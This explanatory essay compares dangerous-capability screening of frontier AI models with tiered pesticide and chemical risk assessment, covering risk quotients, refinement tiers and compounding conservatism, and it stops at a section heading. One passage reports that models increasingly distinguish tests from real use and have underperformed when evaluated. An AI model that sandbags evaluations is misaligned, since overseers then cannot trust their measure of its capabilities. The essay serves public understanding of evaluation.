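# Conservative screening of dangerous AI capabilities: how worst-case results are refined, used to decide on release, and explained to the public

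## What a screening assessment is and why AI developers use one

A screening assessment is a quick, inexpensive first check for danger. Where assessors lack information, they assume the worst, so anything that passes is very probably safe, and they study the rest more closely. Regulators of pesticides and industrial chemicals have worked this way for decades, and the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models now do something similar before releasing a new one. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyberattack capability in its safety policy.

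Taken literally, a statement of that kind establishes only that the evidence so far does not rule out the capability. It would be true if Astra had the capability, and also if Astra lacked it but OpenAI's tests were too coarse to show that. A developer that had run no tests at all could truthfully say the same of any of its models. OpenAI did have some basis for concern, citing strong results in preliminary evaluations and the judgement of experts. Still, companies often have to act because they cannot rule out a capability, before they can establish that a model has it.

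### Hazard, exposure and risk

Chemical regulators distinguish between hazard, risk and exposure, which everyday speech conflates. A hazard is a property or situation that could lead to harm in particular circumstances. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. (The European Environment Agency takes both definitions from the Royal Society's 1992 definitions.) Exposure, which connects the two, is whether and how much people actually come into contact with the hazard.

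Linseed and bitter apricot kernels contain hydrogen cyanide, a poison, in a bound form that chewing releases. The poison is the hazard, but the quantities are small, and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) explains in *Why a tiger is a hazard but not necessarily a risk* that it expects no ill effects in people who follow the instructions for eating such foods. Someone who ignores the instructions and eats large amounts of the kernels faces the same hazard but a greater risk, because their exposure is much higher.

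Some organisations assess only whether something is a hazard. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, for example, identifies things that can cause cancer without working out the risk to individuals. *Pesticide Hazard vs. Risk*, from the US National Pesticide Information Center (NPIC), compares this to recognising that a car is a hazard without looking at how anyone drives it.

Testing what an AI model can do is closer to identifying a hazard than to estimating a risk. Risk also depends on exposure, which for an AI model would mean who can use it, what they want from it, which safeguards stand in their way and what else they would need. For example, someone who learns from a model how to grow a pathogen still needs the pathogen and a laboratory. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for AI developers, notes that standard tests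 examine isolated tasks and leave out barriers such as restricted access to dangerous materials. A model may therefore score high on such a test and pose only a modest risk.

### Screens, flags and two kinds of error

The main reason to screen first is that measuring every risk properly from the start takes too many resources. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Hazard and risk assessment of chemicals* advises beginning with a simple, generic approach and refining it later as resources and local conditions allow. Under a 1999 law, Canada had about 23,000 substances to consider, too many for any agency to study each in depth. Screening let the Canadian authorities recommend no further action on some and set others aside for fuller study.

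The Canadian example comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Exposure Assessment Tools by Tiers and Types*, which describes the usual form of the two stages. A screening assessment uses readily available data, simple equations and conservative assumptions, which are chosen so that any error overstates the danger. For example, the assessor might assume that everybody in a town drinks from its most contaminated well. The result is typically a single figure at or above the high end of the exposures the assessor expects in reality. A refined assessment replaces those assumptions with data on the specific case, such as which wells people use, how many people drink from them and how much they drink. It also often uses distributions instead of single figures. It costs more and takes longer, but is more accurate.

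The logic of a screen is lopsided, and a little notation makes this plain. Let *T* be the true exposure, *S* the screening estimate and *L* the limit above which regulators would worry. If the conservative assumptions do their work, *T* is no greater than *S*. Then:

- if *S* is below *L*, *T* must be below *L* as well, and the assessor can clear the substance;
- if *S* is at or above *L*, *T* may lie on either side of *L*, and the assessor has learned only that the question remains open.

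A result of the second kind is a flag for closer study or protective measures, not a finding of harm. The EPA therefore considers screening results suitable for setting priorities, comparing sites and ruling out routes of exposure. The method is reliable only if *T* is no greater than *S*. If an assumption that seemed cautious was too mild, a dangerous substance can pass the screen.

A screen can make two kinds of error. It can flag something safe, which is a false alarm, or clear something dangerous, which is a miss. For a given test, a stricter limit reduces misses but causes more false alarms, so reducing both requires a better test.

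AI developers deliberately err towards false alarms. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this is because overlooking a harmful capability has worse consequences than running some additional tests. That is a sound argument for more testing, but the comparison changes when developers use the screening result itself to decide whether to release a model. A false alarm can then deprive people of whatever good the model would have done. In cybersecurity this loss may be considerable, since the skill attackers use to find flaws also helps defenders find and repair them.

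METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed a protocol for judging the dangers of models that act autonomously. It wanted a small team to be able to complete the protocol in about a month for a few million dollars, which is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. It also wanted the results to put a meaningful bound on catastrophic risk without being overly conservative. These aims conflict, because inexpensive tests leave more unknown, and a cautious assessor makes pessimistic assumptions about what is unknown.

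### What AI developers test for

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. General-purpose models can perform many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry, whereas older systems each did one thing. The model acquires these abilities in training, and developers do not programme them one by one. Developers have to test a new model to find out how it behaves, because they cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train it (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

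A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. This differs from testing whether the model behaves as its makers intended. As the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) points out in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a perfectly obedient model may be dangerous because it obeys a malicious user. Most developers concentrate on the same few areas:

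- **Biological and chemical weapons.** Evaluators put questions to the model about practical problems in virology and compare its answers with those of professionals. In more ambitious studies, novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model's help.
- **Cyberattack.** The model attempts "capture the flag" exercises, in which it must break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Harder versions require it to discover and exploit unknown flaws in test software without human guidance.
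- **Automated AI research.** The model works on research-engineering problems, and evaluators score it against human experts. The worry here is that AI systems could speed up their own development beyond what people can supervise.

Nearly all of these are proxy tasks, safe substitutes for things that nobody may lawfully or responsibly try. They vary widely in cost and realism. Of the approaches the Frontier Model Forum describes, the cheapest is to compare a new model's scores with those of an older model already judged safe enough. If the new model does better, evaluators may check whether it can overcome a particular obstacle, or "bottleneck", that has so far kept amateurs from causing great harm. The most expensive is to simulate a large part of an attack from start to finish. These approaches progress from screening to refinement, although developers often run the different kinds of test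 in parallel.

Evaluators make conservative assumptions at several points. They may test a version of the model with many of its safety restrictions removed, because they assume determined attackers could get round them. They may also take a human expert's performance as the limit. If a novice does far worse than an expert even with the model's help, that is evidence that the bottleneck remains. A result near expert level is inconclusive, because passing a virology test doesn't show that someone could make a weapon.

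### Capability thresholds and what follows from crossing one

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each area of capability it covers. Both are defined in terms of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarizes a High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented pathways to it.

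| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in making known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole making of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and executes novel attacks on such targets from a general instruction |
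| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a very able mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI commits to not deploying a model with High capability until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. For biology and cybersecurity, these safeguards include protections against misuse and security controls on the model itself. Bengio and colleagues list vetting users, restricting access and monitoring use as examples of how developers limit misuse. A model with Critical capability also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Under the 2025 policy, the company commits to halting further development of such a model until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

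Someone has to judge whether performance on proxy tasks amounts to "meaningful help" for a novice, since none of these thresholds is a test score, and the evidence may not settle the question. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies could not rule out through testing that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. In the Astra case, OpenAI also tightened its controls and paused some internal work before it had established that the model was Critical.

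This raises two questions: whether a developer or government may base a release decision on a result it knows tends to overstate a model's capabilities, and what it should tell the public about that result. Bengio and colleagues describe the difficulty behind the first question as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that do not work and waiting for proof may leave society exposed. On the second question, some readers may take "cannot rule out" to mean that the model has the capability, and others may dismiss the phrase as legal wording and ignore a warning that deserved attention.

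### Why compare AI models with pesticides?

Pesticide regulation is a useful comparison because it ties worst-case estimates to a decision about release. In the United States, a manufacturer must register a pesticide with the EPA before selling it, and may also need the agency's permission earlier. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points to the experimental use permit required for pre-market testing of an unregistered product, which the EPA can withhold if the safety data are insufficient. OpenAI's policy similarly attaches some conditions to development and others to deployment. But the pesticide requirements are law and a separate body applies them, whereas OpenAI wrote its own policy and applies it to itself.

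Chemical regulators also have long experience revising their first estimates. The EPA's 1992 exposure guidelines already recommended repeated rounds of assessment, each adding detail only where the detail was worth its cost.

The comparison with pesticides is limited because the help a model gives an attacker can't be measured in a unit equivalent to a dose. Chemists can measure a pesticide's dose, and its properties stay broadly the same from year to year. Toxicologists can relate the dose to the harm, and assessors can then compare the harmful dose with the amount people take in. AI evaluators also lack the data that regulators of other products rely on. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how governments might license frontier AI, repeats Carpenter and Ezell's objection that approval regulation suits settings with large samples and well-defined risks. Drug regulators employ statisticians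 to check evidence from trials, and frontier AI has not produced evidence of that sort.

What a model can do may also increase after it is tested, as users learn better ways of prompting it, programmers build software that extends its abilities, or an attacker combines it with another model whose strengths complement its own. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model which fails a bottleneck test with today's tools may pass the same test with tools released later. Testing itself can also distort the result. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some, in experiments, have performed below their ability when evaluated. Either effect can make a seemingly cautious estimate too low. The Forum suggests leaving a margin for improvements in technique, or treating an assessment as valid only for a limited time and specifying when the developer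 should repeat it.

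## How pesticide regulators move from a worst-case screen to a refined assessment

The EPA assesses a pesticide's danger to wildlife separately from its danger to people, who may eat treated food or drink water containing traces of the chemical. Both assessments begin with a screen. If the screen indicates a possible risk, the agency can refine the estimate, restrict the product's use, or both.

### The risk quotient and the level of concern

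To screen for harm to wildlife, the EPA divides an estimate of exposure by a measure of toxicity. The result is the risk quotient (*RQ*):

*RQ* = estimated environmental concentration ÷ toxicity value

The estimated environmental concentration is the amount of pesticide the agency expects in water or in an animal's food. The toxicity value for short-term (acute) harm to fish is the LC50, the concentration that kills half the animals in a laboratory test. For long-term (chronic) harm, it is the highest concentration at which tests found no adverse effect. The EPA's offices for pesticides and for industrial chemicals were both using this method by the time Bascietto (1990) described it.

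Assessors choose both numbers cautiously. The EPA's *Technical Overview of Ecological Risk Assessment* explains that the acute quotient for fish uses the peak concentration in the water and the LC50 of the most sensitive species tested. For birds, the agency's model uses the upper-bound estimate of residues on food just after application. Because small animals eat more relative to their weight, the model calculates separate quotients for birds of 20, 100 and 1,000 grams.

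The agency then compares the quotient with a level of concern, a limit that it calls a "policy tool". These are the levels on its website as of March 2026:

| | Acute | Acute, restricted use | Acute, endangered species | Chronic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and wild mammals | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Fish and aquatic invertebrates | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Plants | 1.0 | – | 1.0 | – |

The peak concentration for an endangered fish must therefore stay below one-twentieth of the LC50. The chronic level can be as high as 1.0 because the toxicity value is already a concentration at which tests found no harm. For endangered land plants, the agency keeps the level at 1.0 but uses a stricter toxicity value, based on a concentration that affected 5% of the test plants or none, instead of the usual 25%. A result above the restricted-use level indicates a risk that the agency may be able to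 manage by allowing only certified applicators, and people they supervise, to use the product.

### A worked example

A hypothetical insecticide washes into a pond beside a treated field. The screening model predicts a peak of 12 micrograms per litre (µg/L), and the most sensitive fish tested has an LC50 of 20 µg/L. The quotient is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6, which is above the acute level of 0.5.

This does not mean that 60% of the fish would die or that the chance of harm is 60%. The number of fish that die at 12 µg/L depends on how steeply deaths rise with concentration. Whether the pond ever reaches 12 µg/L depends on the soil, the weather and how much farmers spray. A quotient contains none of this information. In 2013, the US National Research Council recommended that assessors of endangered species follow up quotients with estimates of probability, because a quotient does not estimate risk (Levine,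 Giddings and colleagues, 2019, *Overcoming Challenges of Incorporating Higher Tier Data in Ecological Risk Assessments*).

If better data on soil, rainfall and spraying lower the predicted peak to 3 µg/L, the quotient falls to 0.15. This is below the acute level of 0.5, which resolves the concern about common fish. It is still above the restricted-use level of 0.1 and the endangered-species level of 0.05, so the concern about endangered fish remains. The peak would have to be below 2 µg/L to meet the restricted-use level and below 1 µg/L to meet the endangered-species level.

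The EPA has a separate procedure for endangered species. If a screen finds no direct or indirect concern for them, the agency declares that the pesticide has "no effect". Otherwise it usually declares that the pesticide "may affect" a species and carries out an assessment specific to that species or its habitat. Assessors compare where the species lives with where farmers grow the crop, and consider the animal's habits, monitoring data and reports of past incidents to decide whether the pesticide is likely to harm it. If no endangered fish lived anywhere near the crop, the invented insecticide could pass with its quotient still at 0.15.

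### The four levels of refinement

The simplest refinement is to recalculate the quotient with a better exposure figure. The EPA's full scheme goes further, and the agency's *TIM Version 3.0 beta Technical Description and User Guide* describes its origins. In May 1996 the EPA presented two case studies to its Scientific Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts on pesticides. The panel generally reaffirmed the quotient method but urged the EPA to go beyond single numbers and estimate how large the harm would be and how likely. EPA officials who had to make decisions about pesticides had been asking the same questions.

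In 1997 the EPA formed the Ecological Committee on FIFRA Risk Assessment Methods (ECOFRAM). FIFRA is the main US pesticide law. The committee's members came from government, universities, contract laboratories, environmental groups and industry. They completed draft reports in 1999. The agency used these to design a four-level scheme, which the advisory panel endorsed in 2000.

Level I is the risk quotient. It is meant to screen out pesticides that are reasonably certain to cause no concern.

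Level II replaces many of Level I's single numbers with ranges. At Level I, an assessor assumes that birds eat food with residues at the upper bound. At Level II, the assessor uses the whole distribution of residues and estimates the probability and size of the effect in vulnerable areas. Data are often missing, so assessors may have to build plausible distributions from published studies and expert judgement, and the result may still be conservative. They also run a sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to find which contribute most to the uncertainty.

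At Level III, assessors concentrate on the inputs that the sensitivity analysis identified and move from general scenarios to particular species and places. At Level IV, researchers collect field data on the species of concern under the conditions in which farmers use the pesticide.

The sensitivity analysis keeps this affordable. If the estimate for the invented insecticide depended mostly on rainfall, for example, there would be little point in paying for more toxicity tests. The EPA intends to request new data only on the variables assessors are least confident about, and only where more data could reduce the uncertainty.

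If the quotient is below the level of concern, the process ends at Level I. The agency takes the risk to be minimal, provided that users follow the label, and requires no further precautions. If the quotient is above that level, assessors consider whether to move to Level II, based on how far it exceeds the level, which animals the pesticide might harm, how long the chemical persists and whether anyone has reported poisonings. The officials responsible for the decision may also consider the pesticide's benefits, the available alternatives and whether a simple precaution would reduce the risk.

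### Refining estimates of what people eat

For food, the EPA starts from the tolerance, the maximum pesticide residue that may lawfully remain on a given food. Tolerances rest on field trials designed to produce high residues, as an EPA staff paper (1999) explained. Researchers apply the pesticide at the highest rate on the label, harvest as soon as the label permits and take samples at the farm gate, before anyone has washed or processed the crop. The food people eat generally carries less residue.

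The EPA compares a person's estimated intake with a reference dose. To set the reference dose, it takes the highest dose that caused no harm in animal studies and divides it by at least 100. This includes a factor of 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 added a further factor, 10 by default, to protect infants and children. The EPA may use a different factor if reliable data show it to be safe.

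The 1999 paper describes four tiers for estimating intake. For long-term exposure they work as follows:

1. The assessor assumes that residues are at the tolerance and that farmers treat the entire crop.
2. Residues stay at the tolerance, but the assessor multiplies them by the share of the crop that farmers really treat.
3. Average residues from field trials or government monitoring replace the tolerance, and the assessor allows for the effects of processing and cooking.
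4. Special studies add further realism, for example by measuring residues in food bought from shops.

In an EPA example, the tolerance is 20 parts per million (ppm). If farmers treat only 20% of the crop, the residue estimate falls to 4 ppm. Using the average measured residue of 8 ppm instead of the tolerance lowers the estimate to 1.6 ppm.

An example shows how this changes a risk estimate. A child weighs 15 kg and eats 75 g of the food every day. If animals showed no harm at 10 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, dividing that dose by 10 three times gives a limit of 0.01 mg/kg a day. The child and the limit are invented, but the residues come from the EPA's illustration.

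| Tier | Residue in the food | Child's daily intake | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ppm | 0.1 mg/kg | 1,000% |
| 2 | 4 ppm | 0.02 mg/kg | 200% |
| 3 | 1.6 ppm | 0.008 mg/kg | 80% |

The child eats the same food throughout, and only the assessor's knowledge of it changes. The child's intake can be below the limit even when an early estimate puts it at ten times the limit. In a real assessment, the EPA would add exposure from other foods, drinking water and household pesticides, so a single food that took up 80% of the limit would leave only 20% for all the other sources.

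### Why averages do not suit every kind of harm

A refinement has to fit the kind of harm being assessed. The EPA (2007) gives the example of blueberries that carry 1 ppm of a pesticide when treated. If farmers treat half the crop, the agency estimates long-term exposure by assuming that all blueberries carry 0.5 ppm, because people are likely to eat a mixture of treated and untreated fruit over a year or more.

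A group of US states objected to this kind of averaging in the case of metribuzin, a weedkiller. They argued that when a child eats treated carrots, all of those carrots contain residues, whether or not the rest of the crop was treated. The EPA agreed that the objection would be sound if the danger came from a single meal, but it had used the average only for long-term exposure to metribuzin, where it considered the method appropriate.

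To assess harm that a single day's intake could cause, the agency uses the treated share of the crop as a probability. A computer program pairs one person's reported consumption of a food, such as apples, with a residue drawn at random from the measured values. If farmers treat 20% of the crop, the program has an 80% chance of drawing zero. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of intakes that still includes the occasional high one. Before the agency adopted such methods in the 1990s, its acute risk assessments assumed that every food with a tolerance carried residues at that level.

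For drinking water, the first estimates in the 1999 paper assume that the reservoir or pond is at the edge of the treated field, that the soil lets the pesticide escape easily, and that significant rain falls within days of spraying. The EPA (2020) describes two early tiers which assume that the crop covers the entire area draining into a town's water supply and that farmers treat all of it. One refinement replaces that 100% with the share of land under the relevant crops, which the agency works out from land-cover maps and crop statistics. Assessors may also use measurements of the water itself. These vary so much that choosing one representative figure takes considerable judgement, as the agency acknowledged in 1999, so refined assessments also involve uncertain choices.

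### How far refinement can move an estimate

Levine and colleagues describe how the Pyrethroid Working Group, an industry body, refined the screening estimates for pyrethroids, a widely used family of insecticides. The work began because modelled concentrations in water did not match measured ones. The group identified more than 30 sources of uncertainty in the screening model and varied the model's inputs over the range it considered likely in the real world. Estimated concentrations fell 5-fold to 380-fold, depending on the crop. When the group also accounted for how much of the land farmers planted with the crop, the reductions ranged from 11-fold to nearly 10,000-fold. Just a few of the changes eliminated nearly all the cases in which the screen's results had exceeded a level of concern.

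The EPA did not produce these figures. Most of the paper's authors worked for pesticide manufacturers or a consulting firm, so the figures show how much the industry believed the screen overstated exposure. Still, if one crop's estimate is 5 times too high and another's is 380 times too high, no standard correction can turn a screening result into a realistic one, and assessors have to examine each case.

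The same paper gives an example of refining the toxicity side. Researchers have tested pyrethroids on more than 300 aquatic species, and the most sensitive to every one of the chemicals is *Hyalella azteca*, a small freshwater crustacean and standard laboratory test animal. About 95% of the insects and crustaceans tested are at least five times less sensitive than *Hyalella*. That should reassure a regulator much more if the aim is to preserve the community of species as a whole than if it is to protect *Hyalella* itself.

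Refinement can also reveal that a danger lies somewhere else. Pyrethroids bind strongly to sediment, so adding sediment to a test tank greatly reduces their effect on animals swimming in the water but may increase exposure for animals that live on the bottom.

### A low tier can clear a product but cannot condemn it

According to the EPA's *Appendix E. The Risk Quotient Method and Levels of Concern*, a quotient above the acute level indicates a "potential" for risk, and regulatory action "may be warranted". The invented insecticide's quotient of 0.6 was therefore a reason to find out more about the pond, not evidence that the product kills fish.

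Levine and colleagues point out that a higher-tier assessment sometimes confirms the risk that the screen flagged and makes the conclusion more certain.

The law determines what happens while the question remains open. For wildlife, the EPA can weigh a flagged risk against a pesticide's benefits. For residues in food, the legal standard is "reasonable certainty of no harm", so the agency must be able to conclude that a residue is safe. The EPA (2022) explained that it could not determine this for the insecticide chlorpyrifos after a federal appeals court ordered it to issue a final rule. Its analysis, which used the default tenfold margin for children, put combined exposure from food, drinking water and homes above safe levels. The agency revoked the tolerances for chlorpyrifos in 2021, but another appeals court vacated that decision in 2023.

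The EPA could act against chlorpyrifos because it was unable to establish that the residues were safe. It didn't have to prove that they were harming anyone, since Congress had placed the burden of uncertainty on the product. OpenAI is similarly uncertain when it says it "cannot rule out" a capability, but the evidence alone does not determine what should follow, so someone has to decide in advance who bears the burden of that uncertainty.

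### Who pays for better data

Manufacturers pay for most of the data used in these assessments. They must submit studies of toxicity and residues before the EPA will register a pesticide for use on food, and the EPA's *Ecological Risk Assessment for Pesticides* notes that they also conduct most of the environmental studies. The agency's 1999 paper says that companies often gathered new data or ran probabilistic analyses after the agency showed them a completed risk assessment. The public pays for part of the dietary data. The US Department of Agriculture surveys what people eat, which pesticides farmers use and what residues remain on food, and the Food and Drug Administration runs its own monitoring.

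This arrangement gives a company good reason to correct a screen that overstates its product's danger but not to re-examine one that understates it, because a product that passes needs no further study. The EPA guards against selective evidence mainly by reviewing the data itself and having internal committees check the assessments.

Levine and colleagues complain that US guidance contains little about how the EPA will treat higher-tier data, so a company risks running an expensive study with a design that regulators reject. Participants in the 2017 workshop behind their paper recommended that companies agree on the design with the EPA beforehand and begin with simple studies. They also recommended reviewing the pyrethroid assessment to learn where higher-tier data could have been handled better.

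Expensive studies can also be statistically weak. In a mesocosm study, researchers build an artificial pond or stream and observe a whole community of species in it. This is far more realistic than testing fish in a laboratory tank, but researchers can seldom build enough ponds for a strong statistical comparison. They may therefore miss a real effect, so a finding of "no effect" is poor evidence of safety.

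### Restricting use instead of refining the estimate

Regulators can often reduce a risk without measuring it more precisely. Under the four-level scheme, the EPA may consider precautions as soon as a quotient exceeds the level of concern. Levine and colleagues note that changing the label may remove the need for further data. This option is attractive when the precaution is cheap and collecting the data would take several seasons.

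For example, birds and mammals may eat pesticide-coated seeds left on the surface, but modern planting equipment can bury at least 99% of the seeds for some crops, such as maize. The EPA has used this kind of planting to manage the risk when registering products. If the pesticide binds strongly to soil, burying seeds half an inch deep also cuts predicted pesticide runoff by more than 99% in most scenarios.

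A restriction and a refinement can lower an estimate by the same amount. In the pond example, the estimate could fall from 12 to 3 µg/L because new data showed that the pond had never contained more than that, or because a new rule kept farmers from spraying near the water. The first reduction depends on the quality of the data, while the second depends on whether farmers obey the rule and whether it covers what goes wrong in practice. For instance, seeds that spill while a farmer is loading the planter stay on the surface however well the machine works, so labels need separate instructions for them.

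The EPA now sets some restrictions directly from an estimate of potential harm. In April 2025 it released a strategy with measures to protect more than 900 endangered and threatened species from insecticides (EPA, 2025). The first step in the EPA's *Insecticide Strategy* (2025) is to calculate a "Magnitude of Difference", which draws on the estimated environmental concentration and indicates whether an insecticide could affect whole populations of a species. According to the National Agricultural Law Center's *EPA Releases Final Insecticide Strategy*, the agency then uses the degree of potential impact to decide how many points of protection the insecticide requires against runoff and erosion. Measures such as cover crops, grassed waterways and better control of irrigation earn one to three points each, depending on how well they work.

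### European tiers for aquatic life

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) follows a similar sequence for ponds, ditches and streams beside fields. Its *Guidance on tiered risk assessment for plant protection products for aquatic organisms* (2013) sets out a first tier and higher tiers for both acute and chronic effects. The main aim, according to EFSA's *Pesticides and aquatic organisms*, is to protect populations, with extra protection for fish, amphibians and other aquatic vertebrates. For endangered species, by contrast, the EPA assesses whether a pesticide could harm individual animals.

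European regulators also specify how severe their worst case should be. They estimate pesticide concentrations in water using standard scenarios developed between about 1995 and 2001, which the European Commission wanted to represent "realistic worst-cases". LibreTexts' *Predictive risk assessment approaches and tools* calls this a political concept that leaves scientists considerable room for interpretation. Risk assessors and officials settled on the 90th percentile, a cautious estimate that 10% of expected concentrations would still exceed.

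At the higher tiers, some assessors now use computer models alongside experiments. In 2018 EFSA's panel judged the GUTS family of models fit for predicting deaths from short-term exposure in aquatic ecosystems. These models simulate how a chemical builds up in an animal and when the damage becomes fatal, which helps where concentrations vary over time. Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2024), reports that models of non-lethal effects and of whole populations are still under development and that many questions about them remain open.

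Levine and colleagues note that European regulators use higher-tier studies to refine the estimate for a product that has failed a screen, and also to check whether the lower tiers are as protective as intended.

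## Whether worst-case assumptions make a chemical screen protective

A screen built from cautious assumptions is not necessarily safe to rely on. In *How Protective to the Environment is the Pesticide Risk Assessment*, however, Moore, McCarroll-Butler and colleagues (2021) conclude that the environment in the United States is highly protected because the EPA uses conservative assumptions, models and inputs throughout its assessments. They worked for Syngenta, a pesticide manufacturer, and Intrinsik, a consulting firm.

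Even if every assumption in a chemical screen is cautious, the final estimate can be lower than the true risk, because the model may leave out one of the ways the chemical causes harm. A cautious estimate can also be so far above the true risk that a regulator learns very little from it. Since the 1980s, some critics have accused regulators of greatly exaggerating risks and others have accused them of missing risks altogether.

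### How caution compounds

A screening estimate usually multiplies several numbers, such as the concentration of a chemical in water, the amount of water people drink and the harm per unit of dose. Overstatements in these numbers multiply too. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) gives an example in which risk is the product of five independent factors. If assessors set each factor at twice its expected value, their estimate is 2⁵, or 32, times the expected risk.

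Assessors often choose a high percentile instead of a fixed multiple. Suppose three independent factors each have a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and a log standard deviation of *σ*. The logarithm of a lognormal factor follows a bell curve, which suits quantities that could be, say, ten times higher or lower. If the assessor sets each factor at its 95th percentile, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve, each factor equals e^(1.645*σ*). Multiplying the three gives e^(4.935*σ*).

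The true product is also lognormal. Its logarithm is the sum of three independent logarithms, so its log standard deviation is √3 × *σ*, or about 1.732*σ*. The assessor's figure is therefore 4.935 ÷ 1.732 = 2.85 standard deviations above the median, at about the 99.8th percentile. The chance that the true value is higher is about 1 in 460, much smaller than the 1 in 20 chance that any one input was too low, because all three factors are unlikely to be very high at once.

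The overestimate grows with *σ*, although the percentile stays the same. The product's 95th percentile is e^(2.849*σ*), so the assessor's figure exceeds it by a factor of e^(2.086*σ*), or about 8 when the log standard deviation is 1. The table also gives results for a log standard deviation of 2.3, which means each factor could plausibly be a hundred times higher or lower than its median.

| Value of the product (median = 1) | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2.3 |
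|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.5 | about 2,800 |
| Its own 95th percentile | 17 | about 700 |
| Three 95th percentiles multiplied | 139 | about 86,000 |

Some critics overstated the compounding by multiplying the 5% chances together, which for five factors gives a 1 in 3 million chance that the estimate is too low. Finkel (1989), in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, pointed out that this counts only the cases in which all five inputs are too low. One input that is far too low can outweigh four that are slightly too high. For five independent lognormal factors of equal spread, the correct figure is about 1 in 8,500.

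Even that calculation assumes the factors are independent. Finkel notes that an assessor who overlooks a route of exposure may underestimate both the concentration people encounter and the number of people exposed. If the factors always rose and fell together, multiplying three 95th percentiles would give exactly the 95th percentile of the product, and the caution would not compound.

### How large the effect was at waste sites

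Much of the argument about compounding concerned Superfund, the EPA's programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. The agency had decided that, after a clean-up, no more than 5–10% of the people who might be exposed should face a cancer risk above its goal. In *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, Burmaster and Harris (1993), who worked for the consulting firms Alceon and Environ, argued that the EPA's guidance required assessors to combine so many cautious inputs that clean-ups would protect people far more than the agency had decided was necessary.

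*Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments* (Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins, 1997) measured the effect of the EPA's conservative inputs at 141 sites. The resulting risk estimates were 27 times as high as those based on mean values. With mean values, more than 40% of the sites that required a clean-up would have moved into the range where the EPA could choose whether to order one.

A factor of 27 is plausible, because in the example above with a log standard deviation of 1, the three multiplied percentiles are 31 times the mean. But Viscusi and colleagues compared estimates from two sets of inputs, and didn't check either estimate against the number of people who became ill. If the model omitted an important route of exposure, both estimates would omit it too, and the true risk could be higher than either.

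### The charge that caution distorts priorities

Nichols and Zeckhauser's main objection to worst-case assumptions is that they exaggerate some risks more than others. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, regulators could still use the estimates to decide which risks to tackle first. But suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, and assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B then appears two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the two are competing pesticides and the regulator bans B, farmers will use more of A and total harm will rise.

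Comparing upper bounds can also lead a regulator to choose the more dangerous of two options, even when the data are accurate. Suppose one chemical has a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, and another is probably harmless but has a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. A regulator who compares the worst cases will choose the first chemical, although the overall risk from the second is only 1 in 20,000 a year.

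Nichols and Zeckhauser take their real example from 1985, when the EPA tightened its limit on lead in petrol. Opponents said the change would increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA had estimated benzene's risk by extrapolating from workers exposed to concentrations thousands of times higher than those in ordinary air, and had applied the result to the whole US population. Its estimate for lead counted only effects documented at or near existing levels of exposure. For heart disease, it included only white men aged 40 to 59, because the best data covered that group.

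The two estimates were therefore not comparable, but they did not lead to a bad decision. Even with the cautious method, the EPA expected fewer than four cancer cases a year from benzene at service stations, whereas removing lead might prevent 5,000 deaths a year. Further analysis suggested that removing lead would probably reduce benzene emissions overall. The episode shows how uneven caution could mislead a regulator, although a single case can't establish how often this happens.

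Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend that scientists report a range of estimates and the probability of each, and that officials base most decisions on the mean. People who fear cancer more than other causes of death can give each cancer death more weight in the decision, but Nichols and Zeckhauser think it is wrong to express that preference by exaggerating the probability of cancer.

Regulators who use average risks must still decide whose risks to reduce first. Viscusi and Hamilton (1997), in *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund*, objected that the EPA gave a risk to one person the same weight as a risk to a large population, and treated people who might someday live beside an uninhabited site like people already exposed. *The Superfund Debate*, a review of their work published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, replied that waste often spreads slowly and threatens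 only a few neighbours. Multiplying risk by population may leave those few people unprotected, even if the risk estimate is accurate.

### Finkel's defence of high estimates

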